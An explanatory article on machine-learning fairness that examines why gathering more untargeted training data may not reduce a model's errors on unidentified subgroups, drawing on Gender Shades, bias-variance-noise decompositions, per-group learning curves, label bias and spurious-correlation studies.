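# Why collecting more training data may not reduce a model's errors when the underperforming subgroups are unidentified

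## What is the claim, and why are some failing groups unidentified?

Developers train a machine-learning model to make predictions by assembling a training set of examples labeled with the right answers (a photograph of a face with "woman" or "man", a loan file with "repaid" or "defaulted") and adjusting the model until its predictions fit those answers. They then measure its error rate, the share of examples it gets wrong, on a test set of examples that were not used in training.

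A model with a low overall error rate can still do badly on particular kinds of people or cases, and developers who notice this often try to collect more data. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) reports survey answers from 267 industry practitioners, about a fifth of whom said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem in a product. Of those, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy. The survey spread by word of mouth, so the percentages describe only the people who answered.

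In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) described a common situation in which developers know that their model makes mistakes but cannot tell whether the mistakes fall mainly on certain groups. Until somebody identifies those groups, they wrote, "collecting additional training data may not actually improve performance across the board". They kept the sentence in the conference version (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), where they also wrote that it is not always obvious beforehand which groups need attention.

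The researchers had just faced this situation themselves when they trained a neural network to tell women from men on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face images. The network classified 98.4% of the test images correctly, but CelebA does not record race, so they could not use it to check whether the network did worse on black faces than on others. To find out, they needed a second collection, LFW+a, which has 6,880 test faces labeled by gender and race. On those faces, the network misclassified 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men, and 10.2% of black people compared with 5.1% of everyone else.

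### A strong and a weak reading

The strong reading of the claim is that untargeted data (more examples gathered in the same way as before) does not help the failing group. The weak reading is that untargeted data is not guaranteed to help that group and may be a poor use of a budget.

The wording fits the weak reading better. "May not" means only that improvement isn't guaranteed, and "across the board" means for every group, so the claim is true if even one group fails to improve. The strong reading is harder to defend. Some of the new examples will normally come from the failing group, so a defender has to explain why the model learns nothing useful from them. Such an explanation exists for some kinds of error, but not for all.

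Kim and colleagues offered the claim as a reason to build a diagnostic tool and designed no experiment to test it, but one of their comparisons is relevant. They retrained the last two layers of their network on more faces from LFW+a, which they describe as similar to CelebA in its demographic make-up, so the extra faces were not chosen to target the underperforming groups. The error on women fell from 23.1% to 11.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the strong reading. The error on men rose from 0.7% to 1.9%, so performance did not improve for every group. The test is imperfect because the extra faces came from the same source as the test faces, and the network may have benefited from getting used to that kind of photograph.

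If 2% of incoming examples belong to the failing group, 10,000 new examples will include about 200 from it, and a team that wants 1,000 must pay to collect and label about 50,000. A team that knows which group is failing can look for those 1,000 directly. It can also check afterwards whether the group's error fell, which a team can't do without identifying the group.

### How an average hides a group

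A group, or subgroup, is any subset of the cases a model handles, such as people of one sex, X-rays from one hospital or questions on one topic. A group label marks which group an example belongs to. With group labels, a developer can compute the error rate for each labelled group, and the highest of these is the worst-group error. An unidentified group is one the model does badly on but nobody has named, labelled or measured separately.

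The average and the group rates stand in a fixed relation, which Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, state for expected loss and which holds for error rates as a special case. Provided that the groups do not overlap and together cover every case,

average error = (share of group 1 × error on group 1) + (share of group 2 × error on group 2) + … and so on through all the groups.

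A model with a 3% error rate on 98% of cases and a 40% error rate on the remaining 2% has an average error rate of 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 40%, or 3.74%. If the model did as well on the small group as on the other cases, the average would be 3%, only about three quarters of a percentage point lower. Even if the model got every case in the small group wrong, the average would still be under 5%.

Reading through the errors does not necessarily reveal the group. A test set of 5,000 examples would contain 100 from the small group, 40 of them errors, along with 147 errors from the rest. Someone reading all 187 errors without group labels would see mostly other kinds of mistakes. A falling average error rate does not show that the group is doing better, either. If a new round of data cut the majority's error rate to 2% while the small group's rose to 50%, the average would drop from 3.74% to 2.96%,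 and a team watching only the average would conclude that the new data had worked.

The face classifier that Kim and colleagues trained is a real example of the same calculation. It misclassified 23.1% of the women and 0.7% of the men in the LFW+a dataset. Because women made up only 21% of the faces, the overall error was 5.4% (0.21 × 23.1% + 0.79 × 0.7%), even though about nine in ten of the mistakes were on women.

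Averages matter in training as well as in testing. In standard training, called empirical risk minimization, developers choose the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where loss is a numerical penalty for each wrong or unsure prediction. Every example counts equally, so a group with 2% of the examples has 2% of the weight. Cutting the error rate of the other 98% by one percentage point therefore lowers the average error rate as much as cutting the small group's by 49 points. A flexible model may learn to handle both groups, but when improving one means doing worse on the other, minimizing the average tends to favor the larger group.

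### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration on commercial products. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labeled a photographed face "male" or "female". None of the companies said what training data it had used, and none had published its service's results on existing gender-classification benchmarks.

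Those benchmarks would have been of limited use for finding a gap between groups. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government face benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, another public collection. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience. So they built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). They chose parliaments with high proportions of women, in countries with populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

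A dermatologist gave the definitive skin-type labels on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The annotators assigned gender from names, titles and appearance, using the same two categories as the companies. Crossing skin type with gender gave four groups, the smallest of which, darker women, held 21.3% of the faces. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

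| Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women accounted for between 61% and 72% of each service's errors, while lighter-skinned men, who made up 30.3% of the faces, accounted for at most 2.4%. The worst-group error also depends on how the faces are grouped. For Microsoft's service, it is 10.7% when faces are grouped by gender, 12.9% by skin type, and 20.8% by both. An auditor who checked gender and skin type separately would have found a problem each time but underestimated its size.

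A buyer who saw only the overall accuracies, 87.9% to 93.7%, might well have thought the services fit for general use. The services would have looked even better on a less balanced test set. If the error rate for each of the four groups stayed the same but the faces were in IJB-A's proportions, Microsoft's overall error rate would be 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and IBM's would be 5.1% instead of 12.1%. Real results on IJB-A would differ because its photographs are less uniform than official portraits. A single overall score hid the gap between groups, and the usual test sets made it harder to see because they contained few of the people on whom the services failed.

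Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether poor photographs could explain the result, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where image quality was consistent and skin types varied widely. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker women. The cause of the gap is less certain. They suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, but they could not check without access to that data. The figures describe products from 2017, and Rolf and colleagues note that companies later collected more data for the groups the audit had named.

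### Why groups stay unidentified

Measuring the services' errors on darker-skinned women took a purpose-built collection, even though they are not an obscure category. The plainest reason is that nobody had recorded the labels. A data set usually contains what its makers needed for the task, which for CelebA did not include race. In the interviews reported in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, most practitioners said their teams had no process for assembling balanced or representative data. One data scientist described the approach to new data as "If it is available to us, we ingest it."

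Sometimes developers want the labels but are not allowed to collect them. Companies that make software for American schools told the interviewers that school policies and a federal privacy law typically stop them from recording pupils' demographics. One interviewee pointed out that figures for a whole school are a weak substitute, because the product may be used only with gifted pupils or only with those who need remedial help.

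Laws differ on when firms may collect or use sensitive personal data. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act, extending permission to process data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias from builders of high-risk AI systems to firms that build or use any AI system. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The rule does not require the newly covered firms to look for bias. In the United States, according to a summary by the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, lenders may not ask credit applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex except in certain circumstances, such as when collecting data on certain home loans.

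Even with complete records, a team must choose which combinations of traits to examine. Twenty yes-or-no traits define 40 groups when taken one at a time and 77,520 when taken four at a time. Nobody lists that many by hand, so teams test the combinations that occur to them, which depend on who is on the team. One interviewee's team caught its image-captioning system describing female doctors as nurses, and credited a carefully designed test set. The same interviewee recalled complaints that a system sold worldwide recognised celebrities from some countries but kept misidentifying major celebrities from others. Nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like, so adding pictures of them was harder than it sounded.

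Other groups have no everyday name, or none that would occur to someone thinking about fairness. A technical director told the interviewers that people start with ethnicity and gender, but that in automated essay marking the division that matters may be whether the writer is a native speaker. In medical images, one diagnostic label can cover several visibly different forms of a disease, so a group with one of those forms can go unnoticed. When Kim and colleagues ran their diagnostic tool on Buolamwini and Gebru's portraits, the faces on which it detected the least bias were all of men in suits. They took this as a hint that the network was using suits as a sign of maleness. If so, the people at risk of error would include men not wearing suits, and demographic forms don't list that group.

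Often, teams can only wait for complaints. "How do you know the unknowns that you're being unfair towards?" asked one software engineer, whose answer was to release the model and see whether anyone objected online. About half of the survey's respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. Among those whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected they might have missed some.

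## Which errors does more data remove, and how quickly for a small group?

Teams often keep collecting data while they wait for complaints. Whether this helps an unidentified group depends on why the model gets that group's cases wrong. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into noise, bias and variance, and argues that each calls for a different remedy.

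### Noise, bias and variance

A training set is partly a matter of luck. If the developers had drawn a different random sample of the same size, they would have ended up with a somewhat different model. For any one case, imagine training a model on each of many such samples and collecting all the predictions. The main prediction is the one that most of these models make. The optimal prediction is the best guess that anyone could make from the recorded features, that is, the answer that is right most often among cases with the same features. For a model that sorts cases into two classes, Chen and colleagues use these definitions:

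- Noise is how often the optimal prediction is wrong: N = P(Y ≠ y*), where Y is the true answer and y* the optimal prediction.
- Bias is 1 if the main prediction ỹ differs from the optimal one and 0 if it does not.
- Variance is how often a single model departs from the main prediction: V = P(ŷ ≠ ỹ), where ŷ is that model's prediction.

Averaging over all the cases in group g gives their Theorem 1:

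expected error on g = noise of g + bias of g + variance of g.

When the loss is the squared distance between prediction and truth, the three terms add up. When a prediction is just right or wrong, the noise and variance terms carry weights. Suppose nine in ten loan applicants with a certain file repay. The optimal prediction is "repay", and the noise is 10%. If eight in ten models predict "repay", there is no bias, the variance is 20% and the expected error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%, or 26%. Extra data that made the models agree on "repay" would lower the error to 10%, and no amount would lower it further. Now suppose eight in ten models predict "default". The main prediction is wrong, the expected error is 74%, and making the models agree on "default" would raise it to 90%. Variance is therefore subtracted wherever the main prediction differs from the optimal one.

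More examples reduce variance, which is large when a flexible model has seen so few members of a group that a handful of unusual cases can swing its predictions. Chen and colleagues suggest collecting more samples from that group. Averaging many models also lowers variance and needs no new data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on resampled versions of a census data set about income, combined their predictions by vote, and made no prediction where too many models disagreed. The gap in false negative rates between men and women fell from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points, partly because the method skipped hard cases, on which the error rate was close to 40%. A version that averaged the models first, and so skipped fewer cases, cut the gap only to 5.8 points.

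Reducing bias requires a different model. A straight line fitted to a curved relation will fit one stretch of the curve well and the others badly, however many data points are used. If one group's cases lie mostly on a badly fitted stretch, the errors will fall mostly on that group. The remedy is a model flexible enough to fit both groups, but flexibility increases variance. When Chen and colleagues tried a separate classifier for each group, both groups' error rates rose because each classifier had fewer examples to learn from.

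As a model gets bigger, its error on a group can rise before falling again. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) calculates the error of simple linear networks trained on groups whose inputs differ in scale, as when one hospital records a weight in grams and another in kilograms. With two groups, the error on each peaks when the number of units in the network is close to the number of examples from the larger-scale group, and again when it reaches the total number of examples. The calculation assumes almost no regularization, the penalty developers usually add to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. But the same pattern appeared in experiments on two standard image collections, so a team that enlarges its model to help one group should measure the error on every group again afterwards.

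Noise depends on what the data set records. Chen and colleagues think of it as the effect of unmeasured variables. Measuring some of those variables can lower the noise, but adding more rows with the same columns cannot. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and He (2023) similarly distinguished gaps inherent in the data from gaps caused by decisions made in developing the model. They found that the best existing fairness methods removed the gaps caused by development decisions on standard tables of data. When the tables had missing values, there was still a lot of room for improvement in handling the gaps inherent in the data.

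### When one group is harder to predict

Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that if two groups have different amounts of noise, no model can have the same expected error on both unless its developers obtain additional information or accept more bias or variance than the optimal classifier has. For the errors to be equal, an opposite difference in bias and variance must cancel the difference in noise, and the optimal classifier has no bias or variance.

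If the best possible error is 25% on one group and 5% on everyone else, a developer who insists on equal error rates and measures nothing new can only reach them by making the model worse for everyone else. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a general bound which implies that any rule with equal error rates would then be wrong at least 25% of the time overall, even if the harder group made up only 2% of cases. The paper also proves that limited samples and a limited class of models can each cause gaps on their own, in line with the variance and bias terms. The result about samples concerns the worst possible task for a given learning method, so it does not predict the size of the gap on an ordinary task.

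Proposition 1 limits how far a gap can close, but a failing group can still improve. If a group has 25% noise and a 40% error rate, its error rate could fall by up to 15 percentage points.

### Wrong labels

All three terms are defined on the assumption that the recorded labels are correct. Chen and colleagues did not study label errors, but for some failing groups these may matter more than the number of examples.

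Labeling mistakes that occur equally often in both directions do limited harm. As long as they affect fewer than half of the labels, the most common label for each kind of case stays the same, and a flexible model with enough examples will learn it. Mistakes that lean one way are worse because they can change which label is most common. Suppose that 70% of a group's patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and that doctors miss it in 40% of those who have it. The records will show the disease in only 42% of these patients (0.7 × 0.6), so the best prediction of the record is "healthy", which is wrong for 70% of them. More records from the same doctors would only reinforce that prediction. A test set labeled by the same doctors would put the error rate at 42%, so the team would underestimate the model's true error rate.

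Bias of this sort can even make a model appear to work well for a group that it serves poorly. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* reports that a model for predicting patients' opioid use scored 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It examines bias upstream of the model as a possible reason for such inflated scores.

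Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately added one-sided label errors to training data and tested the resulting models on data without them. In census data on income, they took 20% of the women in the training set who earned more than $50,000 and relabelled them as earning less. The gap between men and women in the true-positive rate, which is the share of actual high earners the model recognizes, rose from 0.08 to 0.21. It rose to 0.52 when they relabelled 80%. In a collection of chest X-rays, the corresponding gap between the sexes went from 0.01 to 0.09 and then 0.40.

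Ceccon and colleagues then compared models trained with and without the disadvantaged group's data. With correct labels, including women in the income data narrowed the gap by 0.13. With 20% of the high-earning women mislabelled, including them brought no benefit (a change of −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08). They conclude that it may be better to leave a group out than to include it with biased labels. Their figures support the weaker conclusion that adding such data may not help, because in six of the eight comparisons the change was smaller than its standard deviation.

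The damage from mislabelling one group's data depends on whether the model can tell that group from the others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases in several sets of medical images. Where a classifier had trouble telling the two groups' images apart, there was no significant loss of accuracy, because the model learned the right answers from the other group and applied them to both. As the groups became easier to separate, the mislabelled group did worse. Ceccon and colleagues found the same pattern in tabular data. In the two data sets whose features revealed least about group membership, the gap between groups did not change significantly even when they flipped every positive label in the disadvantaged group.

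### A learning curve for each group

How fast does extra data remove the removable part? A learning curve shows error as a function of the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues give each group its own curve and assume that, beyond some minimum number of examples, it follows an inverse power law:

error on g = a · n_g^(−b) + floor,

where n_g is the number of training examples from group g. The constant a sets the size of the removable part, and b sets how quickly it shrinks. The error floor is what remains however many examples of the same kind the developers add. It consists of the group's noise and whatever bias the model keeps with unlimited data.

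Theory gives some support for counting the group's own examples rather than the whole training set. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) gives guarantees for each group's error when the available models include an accurate one for each group. The guarantees improve with the expected number of examples from that group, which is the total number of examples multiplied by the group's share.

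That number can be small in a data set that looks large enough. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a data set of 20,413 patients for predicting kidney injury, 508 of them Asian. A standard calculation gives a minimum sample of 511 patients for such a model, and a random sample of that size would include about 13 Asian patients.

When developers collect data at random, every group's count grows by the same factor. Under the formula, if b is the same for all groups, the removable part of every group's error then shrinks by the same proportion. With b = ½, doubling the data removes 29% of it, whatever the group's size. A small group's error falls by more percentage points than a large group's because it starts with more removable error. The difficulty for a small group is that it starts with few examples and random collection adds new ones slowly.

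### A worked example

Suppose the error on each group g is 0.05 + 3/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples from that group. Every group then has the same 5% floor, and examples from one group don't affect the error on another. A team has 10,000 examples, of which 200 come from a group that makes up 2% of the population. The table shows the effect of buying different sets of data.

| Training data | Examples from the group | Error on the group | Error on the rest | Average error |
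|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random examples | 200 | 26.2% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| 10,000 more at random | 400 | 20.0% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| 200 more from the group only | 400 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 more from the group only | 10,200 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 500,000 more at random | 10,200 | 8.0% | 5.4% | 5.5% |

Random collection reduces the group's error by more points than anyone else's, but 200 targeted examples would help the group as much as 10,000 random ones. Getting the group's error down to 8% takes 10,000 targeted examples or half a million random ones. Random collection lowers the average error more, however, to 7.4% with 10,000 examples, compared with 8.0% for 10,000 targeted ones. A team that judged its data purchases by average error would therefore choose random collection, leaving the group's error at 20%.

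If the small group's floor is instead 0.25 and the removable part of its error is unchanged, the group starts at 46% error. Random collection lowers this to 40% and targeted collection to 28%. The benefit of more data depends on how much of the present error lies above the floor, so a high floor alone is no reason to stop collecting. But if the group's error is 0.25 + 0.17/√n_g, it starts at 26.2%, as in the table, and 10,000 random examples lower it only to 25.9% and 10,000 targeted ones to 25.2%. In this case neither option would help the group much, and the money would be better spent on new variables, better labels or a different model.

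After 10,000 more random examples, the average error falls from 8.4% to 7.4% if the group has the low floor and to 7.5% if it has the high one, so it barely distinguishes the two cases. The group's current error can't be used to tell them apart either, because it is 26.2% in both.

The team can tell the two cases apart by the slope of the group's curve. If it retrains on half its data, leaving 100 examples from the group, the group's error should rise to 35% in the first case and to 26.7% in the second. This requires no new training data, but the team can't draw the curve without knowing who is in the group, and it needs enough test examples from the group. With 100 test examples, the margin of error around a measured rate of 26% is about nine points either way, which is as large as the difference the team is looking for.

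### Experiments on income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied these ideas to three data sets. The first, Adult, contains 32,561 census records. The task is to use 105 features, such as education, age and marital status, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the people are women. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, without including sex as a feature.

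The model performed worse for men on some measures and worse for women on others. Men had an overall error rate 8.5 percentage points higher, with a wide margin of error of 6.9 points. They also had a higher false positive rate, at 11.1% compared with 3.3% for women. Women had a higher false negative rate, as the model missed 44.8% of the women who earned over $50,000 and 38.8% of the men who did.

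The researchers trained on random subsets of increasing size and averaged the results over 50 trials. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap in false negatives by 40%. The extra examples were drawn at random, not chosen to include more women, so this is evidence against the strong reading of the 2018 claim. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 4 points for false negatives and 8 points for false positives. The model's false-positive gap was already about that size, so more census records would probably not narrow it.

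Noise could account for some of what remains. An estimate that compares each person with the most similar people in the data put the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women earned over $50,000, so it makes sense that men's incomes are harder to predict. Two other methods also gave men the higher upper limit, so together the estimates are decent evidence that men's incomes are noisier. They are poor evidence of how much noisier, because one of those two methods puts the noise for men at no more than 4%, well below the 10% minimum from comparing similar people.

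The second data set contains the clinical notes of 25,879 adult intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. A logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) used the words in the notes from the first 48 hours to predict whether each patient would die in hospital. Chen and colleagues compared its errors across five self-reported ethnic groups. White patients made up 71% of the total, but Hispanic patients, who made up about 3%, had the lowest error. The mixed category "Other" had the highest. Neither the number of examples nor the death rate determines by itself how the groups rank, since 10.9% of Black patients and 10.3% of Hispanic patients died, yet the two groups had very different errors.

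As the training set grew, the error fell for all five groups and seemed to level off. Some of the gaps between groups narrowed.

The researchers then looked for kinds of patients for whom the gaps were especially large. They sorted the notes' contents into 50 topics using a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together. For each topic, they calculated each ethnic group's error rate, giving more weight to patients whose notes dealt more with that topic. Most topics are easy to recognize from their words, such as "metastatic", "tumor" and "malignant" for cancer. For cancer patients, the error rate ranged from about 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those in the "Other" category. For cardiac patients, it ranged from about 5% to 20%. Some of these figures are based on few people, since the whole data set has only 583 Asian and 832 Hispanic patients.

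For the cancer patients, Chen and colleagues estimated that more data would not reduce the error. They advised collecting new variables instead, such as laboratory results and a more detailed patient history. The 2018 claim holds for this real group, and the researchers found this out only because they looked for such a case. Their search needed the ethnic labels because it compared known groups within each topic.

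Chen and colleagues split the people in the income data by one feature at a time. Among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of the high-earning women and 46.1% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing managerial jobs more finely could help.

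The third data set shows most directly how random and targeted collection differ. It has 13,244 reviews from the website Goodreads, and the task is to predict a review's star rating from its text. Books by women account for 18% of the reviews, and the average squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. As the researchers added reviews at random, both errors fell but the gap remained. In a separate experiment with a simpler model, they kept 1,939 reviews of books by men and increased the number of reviews of books by women from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for books by women fell well below the error for books by men.

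The fitted floors were almost the same for the two groups, 0.0013 and 0.0011, so Chen and colleagues infer that noise explains little of the gap. Floors this low are hard to believe, because they would mean that the text of a review determines its rating almost perfectly. The researchers warn that a floor is difficult to estimate from samples of practical size, and they demonstrate this on artificial data with known noise. The comparison of random and targeted reviews is better evidence, because it does not depend on extending a curve beyond the data.

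Chen and colleagues favor collecting more data over methods that equalize error rates but reduce accuracy, and conclude that additional samples are often enough to reduce a gap. This is compatible with the weak reading of Kim and colleagues' claim, that untargeted data is not guaranteed to help every group. The gaps that narrowed with more data were between groups the researchers could already name and measure, so they could see which gaps were shrinking, estimate where each would stop, and recommend collecting reviews of women's books in one case and laboratory results in another. A team without group labels can collect the same random data and may well get the same improvement, but it cannot tell whether more data would further reduce a particular group's errors.

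### How well real groups fit the curve

Recent work supports the general shape of the formula more than its use for individual groups. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) reports fitting the same three-part curve to whole data sets, over 11,536 training runs. The fitting procedure found a solution every time, but this is weak support for the formula because each curve had only seven points and a procedure can return a solution that fits badly.

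The error floor can stay high even in very large data sets. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports a learning curve based on national population registers. The training sets ran into the millions, but births remained hard to predict.

The evidence for separate groups is less consistent. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took partly trained models and trained them further on datasets of a fixed size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100%. They did this for many groups in chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. On the X-rays, the model was equally accurate for older patients whether the further training included none of them or only them. On the skin photographs, it was almost 10% less accurate for images from one source when the further training included none from that source.

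Alloula and colleagues also checked three common explanations for why some groups respond and others don't: that the group was rare in the earlier training data, that the model initially did badly on it, or that one of the two answers was much more common in it. None consistently predicted the response. X-rays of patients with medical support devices made up less than a fifth of the earlier training data, yet increasing their share in the later training did not lower the model's loss on them. Some of the groups with the worst initial results also barely improved.

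These experiments show that the worked example is too strict in assuming that each group learns only from its own members. Rolf and colleagues use a law that also counts the other groups' data. The experiments do not show that a group needs no examples of its own, because they varied the mix of groups and not the total amount of data, and the models had already seen some examples from every group. When Alloula and colleagues tried fitting power laws to their groups, small changes in the data altered the curves a lot, so they used straight lines instead. A forecast of how many more examples a particular group needs is therefore a rough guide at best, particularly for a small group, whose error is hard to measure.

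The formula also assumes that adding examples from a group can only lower its error. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, reports that even on carefully curated real data sets, a model trained on more examples sometimes did worse than one trained on fewer.

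## Can adding data make a group's results worse?

New examples can make a group's results worse because one model usually has to serve every group. This can happen when the examples come mostly from other groups, when the collection method favours some answers over others, or when the examples come from a different source, such as a second hospital.

### More examples from the majority

Suppose a model is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds show water in the background and most photographs of landbirds show land, so the background alone usually gives the right answer. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in every group. A model that relies on it will do badly on waterbirds photographed on land and landbirds photographed over water. Adding more photographs of ducks on ponds won't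 correct these errors and may strengthen the model's reliance on the background.

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) trained an image network in the usual way on Waterbirds, a standard collection with 4,795 training images. The network was right 89% of the time on average but only 63% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They then kept the features it had learned, discarded examples from the larger groups until all four were the same size, and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy rose to 88% on the worst group and 93% on average. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 36% to 83% but lowered the average from 95% to 91%.

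In these experiments, the last layer, which turns features into an answer, did better on the small groups when it learned from equal numbers of images from each group. The network had already learned its features from all the images, so the experiments don't show that the developers would have been better off without the majority's photographs.

### How a large group pushes the boundary

Chaudhuri and colleagues explain the effect geometrically, by analysing a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary and leaves the widest possible gap on either side. Training a linear model in the standard way with the usual loss leads to this boundary whenever a straight line can separate the training examples. The boundary's position depends only on the examples nearest to it, which are the extreme points of each class.

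In the simplest case, each example has one measurement, and the two classes have the same bell-shaped spread. The boundary lies halfway between the highest value in the lower class and the lowest value in the upper class. The more examples a class has, the further its most extreme example tends to lie from the class's centre. A much larger class therefore extends further towards the smaller one, which shifts the boundary in that direction, so more new cases from the smaller class fall on the wrong side.

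The table works this out for two classes whose centres are eight standard deviations apart, with the boundary at its average position.

| Large class | Small class | Shift towards the small class (standard deviations) | Errors per 100,000 new cases from the small class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.67 | 44 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.76 | 59 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.64 | 38 |

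Adding 10,000 examples of the large class alone raises the small class's errors by about a third. Adding 100 examples of the small class as well, the number random collection would include on average, lowers those errors slightly. In this model the harm comes from a change in allocation, each group's share of the training set. The error rates are very small because the theory assumes that the training examples of the two classes don't overlap.

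In the bird example, each class contains a large group and a small one, and the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Each photograph can be plotted by two measurements, the bird's shape and the background. The best boundary for all four groups uses shape alone. But the two large groups (waterbirds on water and landbirds on land) spread out further and come closest to this boundary, while the few examples in the small groups lie well away from it. Tilting the boundary so that it also uses the background widens the gap between the large groups. This adds no training errors, because none of the small groups' examples lie far enough out to fall on the wrong side. Some new photographs of waterbirds on land will lie that far out, and the model will get them wrong.

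Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that adding data makes a group's results worse when the large groups' extreme points lie further from their centres than the small groups' do, and the difference is somewhat greater than the distance between two groups of the same class with different backgrounds. As the large groups grow, the boundary approaches the one the model would have learned without the small groups. With high probability, discarding majority examples gives a lower worst-group error.

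The result depends on the tails of the data, meaning how values far from the centre behave. With a bell curve, the largest value keeps growing as the sample grows, but a uniform spread has a fixed limit, and large and small groups both come close to it. The boundary then settles in the right place on its own, so discarding data gains nothing and can even do harm. For two classes with a uniform spread, the reduced training set has at least roughly a one in sixteen chance of giving a higher worst-class error than the full set.

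The paper's abstract uses the term "heavy tails", but the proofs cover distributions such as the bell curve, which the paper classes as light-tailed, and leave out truly heavy-tailed ones. The proofs also require a straight boundary, groups with the same spread, and training examples that the boundary can separate without error. Real photographs meet these conditions loosely at best. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that discarding data still helped when they kept only the four strongest combinations of the network's features, and that the values of those features did not look uniform. They conclude only that the effect might contribute to the success of discarding data.

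A developer can't discard majority examples without knowing which examples belong to the majority, so this method can't help an unidentified group. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the method has worked. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares discarding majority examples, duplicating minority examples, and giving minority examples more weight. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the choice of method greatly affected worst-group accuracy, while average accuracy stayed high and nearly identical.

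Examples from other groups can also help. *PersonaHate* (2026) tested models on detecting hate speech aimed at each of 12 groups of people. For every group, a model trained on about 67,000 synthetic examples covering 34 groups did better than one trained only on examples about that group. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100%, was 79.9% compared with 55.6%. The broader training set was also much bigger, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the other groups' examples. Still, insults aimed at one group plausibly resemble those aimed at another. In Waterbirds, by contrast, what a model learns about backgrounds from the majority is wrong for the minority.

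### Data from a biased collection process

More data can also mislead when the way people enter the data set depends on the very thing the team wants to know. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error this causes in an average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the data set includes that person, and it is close to zero in a random sample. The formula follows from algebra alone, and its only assumption is that people's recorded answers are correct.

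Even a very small correlation matters in a large population. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for reported support for Donald Trump in a large 2016 election survey. Suppose a survey with that correlation reached 1% of eligible American voters, or 2.3 million people. The second term would be √99, or about 10, and σ is about 0.5 for a roughly even split. Its estimate of Trump's support would be about 2.5 percentage points too low, an error as large as the typical error of a random sample of 400 people.

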